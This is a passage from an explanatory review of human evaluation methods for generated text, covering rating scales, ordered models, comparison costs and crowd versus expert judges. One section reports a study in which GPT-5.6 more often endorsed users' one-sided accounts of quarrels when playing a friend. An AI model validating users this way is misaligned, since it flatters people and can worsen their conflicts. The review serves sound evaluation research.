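Annotators can also supply the detail in words. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023) uses annotators' written explanations to convert their four-category ratings to a 0 to 100 scale. If two people choose the same category but point out different faults, their converted scores differ. The conversion added this detail without changing how much annotators agreed.

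### Detail against noise

These experiments found little difference between scales because people's judgements vary by more than the width of a step. In the study of side-by-side displays, professional translators' scores for the same translation differed by 15.9 slider points on average. If the errors are bell-shaped, a single score is typically off by about 14 points. Rounding to a step of width w adds an error of about w/√12, which is 5.8 points for five equal steps. The combined error is √(14² + 5.8²), or 15.2 points, so matching the precision of unrounded scores takes 17% more ratings.

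| Points on the scale | Typical rounding error | Extra ratings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.6 | 47% |
| 5 | 5.8 | 17% |
| 7 | 4.1 | 9% |
| 11 | 2.6 | 4% |
| 21 | 1.4 | 1% |

Moving from a 3-point to a 7-point scale greatly reduces the number of ratings needed, but going beyond 11 points reduces it very little. Finer scales help more when annotators agree closely. If two people's slider scores differed by only 5 points on average, a 5-point scale would need 170% more ratings than a slider, and an 11-point scale 35% more. A finer scale can only record distinctions that annotators make consistently, so clear definitions and training come first. Howcroft and Rieser report that agreement rose when researchers collected new ratings of the same restaurant descriptions with more detailed instructions.

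The table applies when the ratings spread over several steps. If every text is worth between 85 and 95, a careful annotator with a 5-point scale will give only 5s, and more ratings will not separate the systems.

### Models that use only the order

A researcher who has already collected ratings on a short scale can still avoid assuming equal steps between scores by using an ordered model. The model treats each rating as a sign of an unobserved opinion that lies somewhere on a continuous line. Cut points divide the line into sections, one for each score. An opinion between the second and third cut points produces a 3. The model estimates the cut points from the data, so the sections can have any width.

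Steen and Markert used a version called an ordered logit model for their ratings of coherence and repetitiveness. In its simplest form, for each score c below the highest,

ln(P(rating ≤ c) / P(rating > c)) = κ − (s + a + d)

Here κ is the cut point above score c, s is the quality of the system, a is the generosity of the annotator, and d is how high summaries of the article tend to score. A better system or a more generous annotator makes a low rating less likely. The closely related many-facet Rasch model compares each score with the next one up. Steen and Markert also allow for annotators who favour particular systems and articles that suit some systems better than others.

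Suppose 10% of a system's ratings are 1s, 15% are 2s, 25% are 3s, 30% are 4s and 20% are 5s. If s, a and d are zero, the first cut point is ln(0.10/0.90), or −2.20, and the others are −1.10, 0 and 1.39. The section for a 4 is wider than the section for a 2 or a 3. Raising s gives the model's predicted ratings for a better system.

| Quality (s) | 1s | 2s | 3s | 4s | 5s | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
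| 0 | 10% | 15% | 25% | 30% | 20% | 3.35 |
| 1 | 4% | 7% | 16% | 33% | 40% | 3.99 |
| 2 | 1% | 3% | 8% | 23% | 65% | 4.47 |
| 3 | 1% | 1% | 3% | 12% | 83% | 4.76 |

Each row is better than the one above by the same amount, but the average rating rises by 0.64, then 0.48, then 0.29. Someone who looked only at the averages would conclude that progress was slowing.

Howcroft and Rieser tested how much an ordered model helps by simulating evaluations of two systems. They based the simulations on six real sets of ratings and counted how often each analysis detected a difference they had built in. The ordered model always did better than a linear model, which assumes equal steps, and with 50 texts it detected the difference about as often as the linear model did with 100. The advantage was largest when the systems were close and the ratings noisy. But the simulated ratings came from an ordered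 model, which may not fit real annotators as well.

The choice also matters less when few ratings fall at the ends of the scale. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026), a study in which people rated video captions from 1 to 7, cites this as the reason to expect similar results from the two kinds of model, and it ran its three main analyses both ways as a check. Running both kinds of model is an easy precaution for anyone who prefers the familiar averages.

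An ordered model usually assumes that the distances between cut points are the same for all annotators, as the Rasch model does. It also assumes, like Thurstone's simplest case, that opinions of every system vary by the same amount, which is wrong for a system that is usually excellent and occasionally disastrous. No analysis can recover a difference that the annotators had no way to express. If two systems receive only 5s, the researcher has to ask annotators a harder question, offer finer scores near the top or show the texts side by side.

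## Which method is faster and cheaper

Making a single comparison can take less time than giving a single score, and supporters of comparison often recommend it for its speed. But a study that uses comparisons can still take longer overall if it needs many more of them than scores to reach an equally reliable result.

### Time per judgement

Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007), in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, timed both methods in that year's WMT contest. More than 100 people, few of them paid, spent 330 hours judging translations. Each screen showed a source sentence, a human translation and up to five machine translations. On some screens, judges scored each machine translation from 1 to 5 for fluency and again for how much of the meaning it kept. On others, they ranked the machine translations from worst to best, with ties allowed.

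In a study by Callison-Burch and colleagues, scoring took judges 26 seconds per translation and ranking took 20. Judges also agreed more when ranking, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.37, against 0.25 for fluency scores and 0.23 for meaning scores. The researchers concluded that rankings should replace the scores. But scoring involved two questions about each translation and ranking only one, so ranking might not have saved time in a study that needed only one score. In a third task, judges ranked translations of one highlighted phrase, which took 11 seconds, partly because there was less to judge.

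Shah and colleagues also timed their crowd workers, who either compared or scored circles, piano notes and other items. The table gives the median time for a whole task.

| Task | Comparing | Scoring | Scoring time divided by comparing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages of people in photographs | 31 s | 70 s | 2.3 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 66 s | 134 s | 2.0 |
| Areas of circles | 98 s | 181 s | 1.8 |
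| Relevance of images to a search | 105 s | 185 s | 1.8 |
| Distances between cities | 84 s | 144 s | 1.7 |
| Spelling mistakes in paragraphs | 316 s | 525 s | 1.7 |
| Advertising slogans | 251 s | 342 s | 1.4 |

Comparing was faster in all seven tasks and produced fewer errors in six. The exception was the slogans, where comparing also saved the least time. None of the tasks used machine-generated text, and only the slogans and the paragraphs involved reading any text closely. (These are the revised figures. In the first version of the study, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave 144 seconds for comparing paragraphs, which made the saving look much larger.)

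The times also don't show how long one judgement took, because the comparing version presented the questions in pairs. If each of the ten photographs appeared once, the scorers estimated ten ages at 7 seconds each and the comparers made five choices at about 6 seconds each, so nearly all of the saving would come from asking half as many questions. On the same assumption, choosing between two slogans took about 50 seconds and scoring one took 34.

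The researchers paid 20 cents for either version, so the faster method saved them no money, but it did raise the workers' hourly pay. At the median speed, workers earned about $1.40 an hour scoring paragraphs and about $2.30 an hour comparing them.

With longer texts, reading takes most of the time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. When they also marked the passages they liked and disliked, they took 455 seconds, 9% more. A comparison requires reading two texts, so it can be faster than a score only if the decision takes a large share of the time.

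Comparing seems to save little time when texts are short and simple. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, eight participants were not significantly faster at comparing captions than at rating them, and a rating took only about 10 seconds, much of it spent reading. Comparing saves more when the alternative is laborious. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* estimates that choosing the better of two translations costs about a third less than marking every error. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison and 4.73 minutes to score a document with a rubric.

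### What one judgement is worth

Scores seem to contain more information than choices, because anyone who has scores can sort them to get the choices and can also see the distances between texts. Under the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, processing data can't add information about the truth. If choices were just sorted scores, they could therefore never support a better estimate than the scores themselves.

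Shah and colleagues reject this argument because their workers' error rates showed that people don't choose between two items by scoring both and comparing the scores. The choices contain information that the scores lack, so the theorem doesn't apply.

As mentioned earlier, the choice of method then depends mainly on how noisy each kind of judgement is, and a formula shows why. If a study spreads n scores evenly over d items, the average squared error of an item's final score is

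σ² · d / n

where σ is the typical error of a single score. With ten systems, 1,000 scores and a typical error of 1 point, this is 0.01, so the final scores are typically off by 0.1 points. Shah and colleagues prove that the error from comparisons follows the same expression, multiplied by a factor that doesn't depend on d or n. Twice as many judgements therefore halve the squared error with either method, and once a study is reasonably large, making it larger doesn't change which method is better.

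They suggest that researchers first collect a few judgements of each kind on items with known answers and see which kind is noisier. This is easy for distances between cities but hard for stories, which have no known answers. The theorem also doesn't give the point at which comparing becomes better. In the 2014 version, the highest value it allows for the unknown factor is at least 400,000 times the lowest.

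Suppose that people perceive each text's quality with the same bell-shaped error whether they score or compare, as in Thurstone's simplest case, and that two texts are close in quality. A choice between them then contains 2/π, or 64%, of the information in two scores, because it records only which text seemed better, not by how much. Choices are therefore a more efficient way to compare two systems if one choice takes less than 1.27 times as long as one score. If comparing also reduces the typical error by 20%, a choice can take almost twice as long as a score and still be more efficient.

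Wolfert and Kucherenko (2021), in *To Rate or Not To Rate*, measured speed and reliability using videos of a talking, gesturing avatar rather than text. On each page, participants either chose which of two videos looked more human-like or rated each from 1 to 5. They took 25 seconds per page to choose and 31 seconds to rate. The average over 12 people had a reliability of 0.77 for choices and 0.62 for ratings.

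The ratio R/(1 − R), where R is reliability, grows in proportion to the number of people. It is 3.35 for the comparisons and 1.63 for the ratings, so the rating study would need about twice as many people to match the comparisons. For equal reliability, 25 seconds of comparing replaces about 64 seconds of rating, a much larger saving than the 6-second difference per page.

This estimate probably makes comparisons look better than they are. The reliability measure counts it as disagreement when one person rates everything higher than another does, but this has little effect on the ranking of systems if everyone rates all of them. Participants could also play both videos at once when comparing them, but not when rating them.

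### The number of pairs

With k systems, rating takes k judgements per prompt and comparing every pair takes k(k − 1)/2. Four systems need 4 ratings or 6 comparisons, and ten systems need 10 ratings or 45 comparisons. If a rating takes time r and a comparison takes time c, the two methods take equally long when

k · r = (k(k − 1)/2) · c

which gives

k = 1 + 2 · (r/c)

The lawyers compared about 2.5 times as fast as they scored, so for them comparing every pair is quicker with fewer than about 6 systems, and scoring is quicker with more. If both kinds of judgement take equally long, the break-even point is 3 systems. In Wolfert and Kucherenko's gesture study, a rating took 15.5 seconds and a choice took 25, which puts the break-even point at about 2.2. They recommend ratings for more than three conditions.

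Popp, Keck and colleagues measured this effect at Fraunhofer IIS, a German research institute, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?* (2025). They picked one good and one bad answer from each of four language models, all responding to the same question about a page from the institute's intranet. Each participant judged the eight answers with one of four methods. Most methods covered ten criteria, such as correctness and readability, but best-worst scaling covered only honesty and comprehensibility.

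| Method | Answers per person | Total time | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, 1 to 5 | 80 | 26 min | 20 s |
| Yes or no to each criterion | 80 | 33 min | 24 s |
| Best-worst scaling, sets of four | 56 | 38 min | 41 s |
| Comparing all 28 pairs | 280 | 61 min | 13 s |

Comparing was the fastest method per answer and the slowest overall. Participants made each choice in two thirds of the time a rating took, but they had to make three and a half times as many choices as ratings.

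The break-even formula undervalues comparisons, however, because it counts one rating per text as equal to a full set of pairs. In a full set of 28 pairs, each text appears in seven comparisons. Under the same assumptions as before, and if the comparisons are independent, comparing every pair once is worth k/π ratings per text, or about 2.5 for eight texts. Collecting that many ratings would have taken the Fraunhofer participants about 67 minutes, slightly longer than the comparisons took. Seven choices by one person who keeps rereading the same text aren't independent, so ratings probably still have the advantage, but a much smaller one than 26 minutes against 61.

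### Comparing only some of the pairs

A side-by-side evaluation doesn't have to compare every pair of systems on every prompt. In the translation study of side-by-side judgement, the researchers called a full set of comparisons impractical and chose five pairs of similar systems for each language pair. For Chinese to English, they used 5 of the 45 possible pairs. This was enough to compare the judging methods, but each system appeared in only one pair, so the choices alone couldn't have ranked all ten systems.

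If a study needs one ranking, it can use a sample of pairs that connects all the systems. The next table compares five ways to distribute 900 comparisons among ten systems of nearly equal quality. The last column gives the average squared error of the estimated gap between two systems under the Bradley-Terry model, relative to comparing every pair.

| Which systems annotators compare | Pairs of systems | Comparisons per pair | Relative squared error |
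|---|---|---|---|
| Every system with every other | 45 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Every system with four others, well mixed | 20 | 45 | 1.1 |
| One system with each of the rest | 9 | 100 | 1.8 |
| Two groups of five, joined by one pair | 21 | about 43 | 2.5 |
| A chain of neighbours | 9 | 100 | 3.7 |

With 20 well-chosen pairs, the result is almost as precise as with all 45. The two joined groups give a less precise result with a similar number of pairs because only one pair compares a system in one group with a system in the other. A team could easily create this pattern by accident if it compared five new systems with one another and only one of them with an old system.

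Shah and colleagues tested similar patterns of pairs with 140 crowd workers per task, who compared circles, ages and distances. Comparing every pair gave the most accurate results and comparing pairs in a chain gave the least accurate, broadly as their theory predicted.

If pairs are sampled, the cost also need not grow with the square of the number of systems. Under the assumptions above, 900 comparisons spread evenly over the pairs of ten systems are about as precise as 640 ratings, so comparing is cheaper if a comparison takes less than about 70% as long as a rating. Matching the precision of a rating study takes at most 1.57 comparisons per rating, however many systems there are.

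### Judging several outputs at once

A researcher can collect more pairs per screen. In best-worst scaling, an annotator orders five pairs by reading four texts. Judging the same five pairs one at a time would mean reading ten texts.

Comparing texts in sets of four instead of pairs saves a lot of reading in a large collection but none in a small one. For 100 texts, Kiritchenko and Mohammad's rule requires 150 to 200 sets, or 600 to 800 readings, whereas comparing all the pairs would take 9,900. The Fraunhofer study used 14 sets drawn from its eight texts for each criterion, which took 56 readings, as many as all 28 pairs would take.

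Ranking several texts at once yields more comparisons per text read than judging them in pairs, because the annotator in principle reads each text once. For InstructGPT, a language model released in 2022, OpenAI asked people to rank between four and nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of four outputs contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

The pairs derived from a ranking are not independent evidence. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, the ranking must also put A above C, so the third pair adds no new choice. Four texts have only 24 possible orders, whereas six independent pairwise choices could turn out in 64 ways. An annotator who misreads A may also get every pair that contains A wrong.

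For texts of similar quality, and with the same bell-shaped errors as before, a ranking of k texts contains 3k/(π(k + 1)) times as much information as k scores. That is 64% for two texts, 80% for five and 86% for nine. Counting the pairs in a ranking as independent would overstate the evidence by a factor of 2 for the ten pairs in a ranking of five, and by a factor of 3.3 for the 36 pairs in a ranking of nine.

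The same adjustment applies to the 2007 translation judges. They ranked five translations in about 100 seconds, or about 10 seconds for each of the ten pairs. Those ten pairs provide only as much evidence as five independent ones, so the effective time is closer to 20 seconds per independent comparison.

The overlap also causes problems in training. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), shuffling all the pairs together makes a reward model overfit, so it learns peculiarities of individual prompts instead of general signs of quality. A prompt with nine outputs would also count six times as much as a prompt with four. InstructGPT's developers therefore grouped the pairs from each prompt and averaged over them.

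Longer rankings are harder to produce. Shah and colleagues expect choices to get noisier as the number of options rises, and they cite psychologists who recommend comparing no more than seven at a time. They also prove that more judgements reduce the error at the same rate whether people pick the best of several items or the better of two. Larger sets can therefore save time by a constant factor, but that factor doesn't grow with the size of the study.

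### Money and fatigue

Popp and colleagues calculated that, at €12 an hour, one participant cost €5.29 with ratings and €12.28 with comparisons of all pairs. They then estimated how many participants each method would need to detect differences between the eight texts.

| Method | Participants needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, 1 to 5 | 13 | €69 |
| Yes or no to each criterion | 160 | €1,044 |
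| Best-worst scaling | 153 | €1,170 |
| Comparing all pairs | 187 | €2,297 |

Ratings came out 33 times cheaper than comparing all pairs, but most of that gap comes from the estimated group sizes and only a factor of 2.3 from the time. The size estimates are very unreliable because only five people used each method, which Popp and colleagues acknowledge was too few for meaningful comparisons between models. The number of participants needed varies with the inverse square of the difference to be detected, so if the pilot shows half the true difference, the recommended group is four times too large. The timings are more reliable than the totals, though they are also averages over five people.

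In interviews, three of the five participants who compared all pairs said the work was tedious or exhausting. Some skimmed texts they had already seen, and two said that pairs with a similar style took longer to decide. The participants who used best-worst scaling complained less about repetition and more about having to name a best and a worst text. Among those who gave ratings, the main complaint was scrolling up and down a long page to reread the text.

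The 13 seconds per answer in this study may reflect familiarity with the texts as much as the ease of choosing. Each participant saw every text in seven pairs and could skim it in the later ones. If researchers divided the 28 pairs among several people, nobody would have to see a text seven times, but each choice would probably take longer because more of the texts on each screen would be new to the reader.

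## When crowd workers are the wrong judges

Even with a fast and reliable method, a study can reach the wrong conclusion if its annotators can't see what is wrong with a text. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, therefore urge researchers to hire language teachers, linguists or other experts whenever possible. If they are right, the choice between rating and ranking may matter less than the choice of annotators. Much of the evidence dates from 2021, and the models that wrote the texts are now obsolete, but the experiments are still useful because some of them changed the annotators and kept the method the same.

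### Teachers and crowd workers read the same stories

Karpinska and colleagues took 200 story prompts from a Reddit writing forum. For each prompt, they used one story by a forum user and one by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and cut every story to at most 150 words. Three people rated each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and how enjoyable it was. The raters were crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks, and three English teachers.

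The table shows how far the average rating of the human stories exceeded the average for GPT-2's. The first column gives ranges because three separate groups of workers rated the human stories on three different days.

| Quality | Crowd workers who saw one kind of story | Crowd workers who saw both side by side | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | −0.08 to 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| Coherence | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
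| Relevance | 0.02 to 0.27 | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| Enjoyment | −0.05 to 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences but often strayed from the prompt. The teachers' ratings clearly reflect this, while workers who saw only one kind of story hardly noticed. When each worker rated a human story and a GPT-2 story for the same prompt on one screen, the gaps between their scores for the two grew to about two thirds of the teachers' gaps. The workers were still giving scores, so the improvement came only from showing the stories together. Karpinska and colleagues suspect that people who see only incoherent stories become more generous.

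The teachers didn't need the side-by-side display, but they had more practice than the crowd workers. The same three teachers rated all 200 human stories and, a week later, all 200 machine stories, so they already had a standard in mind when they reached the machine stories. The crowd workers who rated GPT-2's stories had never seen the human ones. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, whereas most crowd workers rated only one or two. Practice, rather than expertise, may therefore explain part of the gap between the two groups. A second group of three certified teachers, hired through a freelance website, gave the same pattern of results, so the pattern doesn't depend on three unusual people.

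The teachers disagreed on some stories despite their expertise. Alpha for GPT-2's stories was 0.54 on relevance but only 0.17 on coherence and slightly below zero on enjoyment. The teachers didn't know a machine had written these stories and spent time trying to work out what the author had meant. Two of them later met to discuss the 60 ratings on which they differed most. In about a fifth of the cases, one of them rejected their own earlier rating, and they settled 80% of the remaining disagreements through discussion. Crowd workers never meet, so they can't resolve disagreements this way.

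### Speed, screening and pay

The three groups who rated the human stories had the same qualifications and started at the same time of day, on weekdays. Their average ratings for enjoyment were 3.37, 3.73 and 3.42, and their alpha for coherence was 0.14, −0.03 and 0.13. On the second day, the human stories scored slightly lower for grammar than GPT-2's. These differences probably come from the workers rather than the day. A few very active workers supplied over half of the ratings, so a handful of new people had a large influence on each new group's results.

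Many of these workers hardly read the stories. On average, 42% of the ratings came from people whose median time per story was under 40 seconds. Mechanical Turk's records overstate the time spent, because a worker can accept many tasks at once and the clock runs on all of them. One worker averaged 360 seconds per story in those records, but Karpinska and colleagues measured the time between submissions and found a median of 13 seconds, about a quarter of what the fastest teacher needed. When they removed the hasty workers from the second day's data, the average rating for coherence rose from 3.92 to 4.33.

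Discarding hasty ratings also changes the price comparison. Collecting 600 ratings of 200 stories cost $144 with crowd workers, $187.50 with the first group of teachers and $262.50 with freelance teachers. If 42% of the crowd's ratings are useless, the rest cost 41 cents each, compared with 31 cents for the first group of teachers and 44 cents for the freelancers.

Researchers usually screen workers by approval rate, the share of a worker's tasks that previous employers accepted, but this didn't solve the problem. Employers rarely reject anything, and an estimated 95% of workers have a rate of 98% or more. Requiring a 99% rate and 10,000 completed tasks still left 35% of the ratings below the 40-second limit. A worker's location made more difference. Workers from countries where English isn't the main language gave the human-written stories 3.45 for coherence, against 3.92 to 4.11 from equally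 qualified workers in English-speaking countries. Karpinska and colleagues recommend a language test, practice stories, a limit on how many stories one person can rate, and filtering by measured time.

Good crowd studies not only filter workers but also give them feedback and pay them well. In *TuringAdvice* (2020), workers compared a model's advice on a real personal problem from Reddit with advice written by a person. They had to pass a qualification exam, received feedback and earned at least $15 an hour, and many of them said they enjoyed the work. Crowd workers usually earn far less. *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation* (2021) cites studies from 2016 and 2018 that put average pay on Mechanical Turk at $2 to $5 an hour, with only 4% of workers earning more than the US minimum wage of $7.25. Someone who earns 20 cents per story has a strong reason to skim.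 But none of these studies varied only the pay, so they don't show how much better the judgements get when workers earn more.

Researchers often leave out details readers need to assess the annotators. Of 45 papers on open-ended text generation from 2018 to 2020 that used Mechanical Turk, 32 didn't report the workers' qualifications and 35 didn't report their pay.

### Could readers tell GPT-3 from a person?

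Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, gave 780 crowd workers five texts each and asked whether a person or a machine had written each one. The texts were stories, local news articles and recipes of a little over 100 words. Workers who saw a mix of human and GPT-2 texts were right 57.9% of the time. Those who saw a mix of human texts and texts from GPT-3, a larger model from 2020, were right 49.9% of the time, which is about chance.

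The workers' explanations are better evidence of poor judgment than their chance-level guesses. If GPT-3's recipes had been as good as the human ones, even a perfect judge of quality would have guessed at chance. In a sample of 150 explanations, 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling and style, and only 25% concerned what the text said. GPT-3 had few problems with spelling. Workers also cited formality, clarity and grammatical mistakes as signs of a human author in some cases and of a machine in others.

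Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of short training with new groups of workers.

| Training | Pay for the task | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.25 | 50% |
| Instructions on what to look for | $1.25 | 52% |
| Three practice texts with explained answers | $1.75 | 55% |
| Three practice pairs, one human and one machine text in each | $2.25 | 53% |

Only the practice texts improved accuracy significantly overall, but not for stories, news or recipes separately. They also shifted people's attention toward content, and the share of reasons that concerned content doubled to 50%. Practising on pairs cost the most and helped no more than practising on single texts, but this is weak evidence about comparing texts in the evaluation itself.

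No experts read the same texts, so the study can't show that experts would have done better. It does show that a few minutes of training won't make a casual reader careful. Gehrmann and colleagues cite the story study, which used English teachers, and a 2020 study that trained its evaluators in person as cases where ordinary crowd workers were not enough to tell human writing from machine writing.

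### Same scale, different people

The clearest test of whether annotators matter more than method comes from translation. *Experts, Errors, and Context* re-evaluated ten English-to-German and ten Chinese-to-English versions of the texts from WMT's 2020 contest. Two or three in each set of ten were by people and the rest by machines. For each language pair, six professional translators marked every error. The penalty was 5 points for a major error, 1 for most minor errors, and 25 for a sentence too garbled to analyse. A separate group of six professionals scored the same translations from 0 to 6, as did crowd workers.

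The table shows the rank correlation between each ranking of the systems and the ranking from the marked errors. The correlations come from the published average scores, and a value of 1 means the two orders are identical.

| Who judged, and how | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals, 0 to 6 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| WMT's original scores | 0.43 | −0.05 |

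Professionals ranked the systems in almost the same order whether they marked errors or just gave a number. For Chinese to English, crowd workers using the same numeric scale produced a drastically different order, and the professionals ranked the crowd's top system seventh. The choice of annotators therefore mattered more than the choice between these two rating methods. The experiment does not show that it matters more than the choice between rating and ranking, because neither method asked people to choose between translations.

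The crowd's scores were also much closer together. For English to German, the professionals' averages ran from 3.32 to 5.16 and the crowd's from 4.85 to 5.31. This fits an earlier report in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) that crowd workers in a project covering 11 languages gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did and corrected them very little.

Linguists made one of the human translations into German deliberately free by rewording an existing translation as much as they could. Professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation, while crowd workers ranked it fifth, behind two machine translations. The study suggests that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check.

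Crowd workers gave only some of the original WMT scores. They judged the Chinese-to-English translations by comparing each one with a human translation instead of the Chinese source, and they ranked the other human translation last of nine. Researchers and translators judged the English-to-German translations, but their ranking was also far from the professionals'. On average, fewer than one rating per sentence survived WMT's quality checks, and the sentences differed between systems. These problems can distort a ranking even when the annotators are qualified.

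Professionals cost more than crowd workers and still disagree with each other. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites agreement between the people marking errors of 0.584 for English to German and 0.412 for Chinese to English. Simulations in *Experts, Errors, and Context* suggest that a study needs about 950 marked sentences per system to come close to the ranking from the full English-to-German data, and about 3,700 for Chinese to English.

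### Faults that sound like kindness

Current models rarely write the kind of nonsense GPT-2 produced, so Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied subtler faults in *What Users Cannot See*. They collected GPT-5.6's answers to 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist.

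Suppose someone writes that a friend cancelled dinner out of spite. An answer can comfort the writer, suggest another explanation, or agree that the friend is cruel. All three may sound warm, but agreeing can make a quarrel worse. Chi and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 agreed with the writer's version of events more often when it played a friend than when it played a therapist.

Lay raters found the different versions about equally helpful. When the researchers asked them directly whether an answer endorsed the writer's view, the majority caught only 60% of the cases that two clinically trained raters had both identified. The majority also wrongly flagged 14% of the answers without that fault.

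Error rates like these make systems look more alike than they are. If one model endorses the writer's view in 40% of its answers and another in 20%, the lay majority would report about 32% and 23%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 9, so a study would need nearly five times as many answers to detect it. Asking the same people which answer they preferred would be worse, because they liked the versions about equally.

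Experts have trouble with hard cases too, so hiring them won't always settle a question. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares subject experts with careful non-experts, though on classifying existing texts rather than judging generated ones. The experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that several language models labeled the same way, but only 60% of the time on texts the models labeled differently. Agreement among the non-experts fell similarly.

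### Forecasts that almost anyone could judge

The best evidence for lay judges is much older. Belz and Reiter's 2006 paper *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of NLG Systems* evaluated five programs that wrote wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs. Nine people with experience of reading such forecasts and 21 without it scored the texts from 0 to 5. The two groups' average scores for the five programs had a correlation of 0.845, and both groups put the same program first and the same two last.

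Five data points make a weak test, and one of them is a program that chose its wording at random. Without that program, the correlation is 0.75. A single non-expert was also less reliable than the group's average. The correlation between one non-expert's scores and the experts' average was typically 0.496, compared with 0.799 for one expert. A group of non-experts can therefore replace experts when the aim is to rank systems, but a single non-expert can't, which matters most for training data.

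The two groups also disagreed about the original forecasts, which professional forecasters had written. Experts gave them a lower average score than non-experts did and placed them third out of six instead of second. One probable reason is that the originals often use the word "later", which regular users dislike because it has a different meaning in another kind of forecast. The experts also saw the weather data behind each text, so they could notice when a forecast didn't match it.

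This explains much of the difference between the studies. The forecasts were a line long, used about 90 different words, and mostly had faults that anybody could see, such as clumsy phrasing. Judging a translation from Chinese requires knowing Chinese, and recognising harmful sympathy takes clinical training. A wrong dosage in a medical answer looks just like a right one to a lay reader. Heineking, Probst and colleagues, in *Ranking Generated Answers*, add that long answers take more time to read and can be good or bad in several ways, so people choosing between two of them often disagree. They had a doctor rank five answers to each of only 20 health questions, because more would have been too much work.

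Whether crowd workers are suitable judges also depends on the quality being assessed. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a 2020 study of summaries which found that crowd workers could judge most qualities acceptably, but not whether a summary was useful or free of repetition. When a text such as a story is written for the general public and the question is whether people like it, lay readers rather than experts are the right judges, provided they actually read it.

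### Do experts judge better when they compare?

The lawyers in JudgmentBench compared documents faster than they scored them. Yang and colleagues recruited 51 practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, and used 30 tasks typical of a large commercial law firm, such as summarising a credit agreement or drafting counterarguments to a brief.

There is no independent measure of how good a legal memo is, so the researchers set each document's quality in advance. They told the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to write each one at an excellent, good or intermediate level in six respects, including depth of analysis and precision. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience judged that the differences resembled those between junior lawyers' drafts. For each task, a lawyer received one document at each level and either compared the three pairs or scored all three documents with a rubric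 that legal experts had written for that task.

| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, averaged over tasks | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgements that favoured the better document | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks in which the combined judgements put "excellent" above "intermediate" | 97% | 57% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 min | 4.73 min |

Many mediocre comparisons can combine into an excellent ranking. This is how the first two rows can show both a very high correlation of 0.908 and a rate of 66.9%, which isn't far above a coin toss. If each of 17 lawyers independently picks the better document 67% of the time, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. The rubric scores didn't improve in this way. In about three quarters of the criterion-by-criterion checks, the better and worse documents earned the same number of points, so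 collecting more scores would mostly have repeated the tie.

A different rubric might have done better. The supplied rubrics contained mostly completeness criteria, and an intermediate memo may well cover every required point less elegantly. In that case, both documents deserved to pass the rubric, though the comparison correctly identified one as better written. Yang and colleagues say their design can't show whether the problem lies with these rubrics or with rubrics in general.

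The documents' length causes a bigger problem. The better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, so always choosing the longer document would have been more accurate than any of the lawyers. To test whether length had influenced the lawyers, the researchers took 300 of the pairs, replaced the weaker document in each with a new version longer than the excellent one, and had 12 of the lawyers judge their earlier pairs again. The lawyers had chosen the excellent document in 70.3% of these pairs the first time, but they chose it in only 43.7% the second time.

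Yang and colleagues estimate the effect of length with a simple model. Let Q be the advantage that the excellent document gets from everything except length, and L the advantage it gets from being longer. Reversing the lengths turns L into a disadvantage of the same size:

before = 50% + Q + L = 70.3%

after = 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

Subtracting the second line from the first gives L = 13.3 points, which leaves Q = 7.0 points. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. The model predicts that lawyers would choose the excellent document 57% of the time if both documents were the same length. That isn't much more than the 54.2% from rubrics, although the two figures cover different sets of pairs and the rubric scores may also depend on length.

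The estimate is rough, and the share that doesn't depend on length could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 57%. A longer memo may also deserve to win because it covers more exceptions, and the new versions may have improved in ways other than length. So the lawyers' advantage from comparing is real on this test, but part of it may be a quick preference for the longer document, which would also help explain why they were so fast.

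Lawyers with up to seven years of practice picked the intended winner about 74% of the time when comparing memos, but those with 20 years or more did so only 55.7% of the time. The senior group's rate was 50.6% with rubrics, so it gained less from comparing than any other group. The group had only seven lawyers, so chance may explain part of the result. But if the most senior lawyers are the best judges, their results cast doubt on the intended order. They may prefer a shorter memo that gets to the point.

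### Two ways to use an expert

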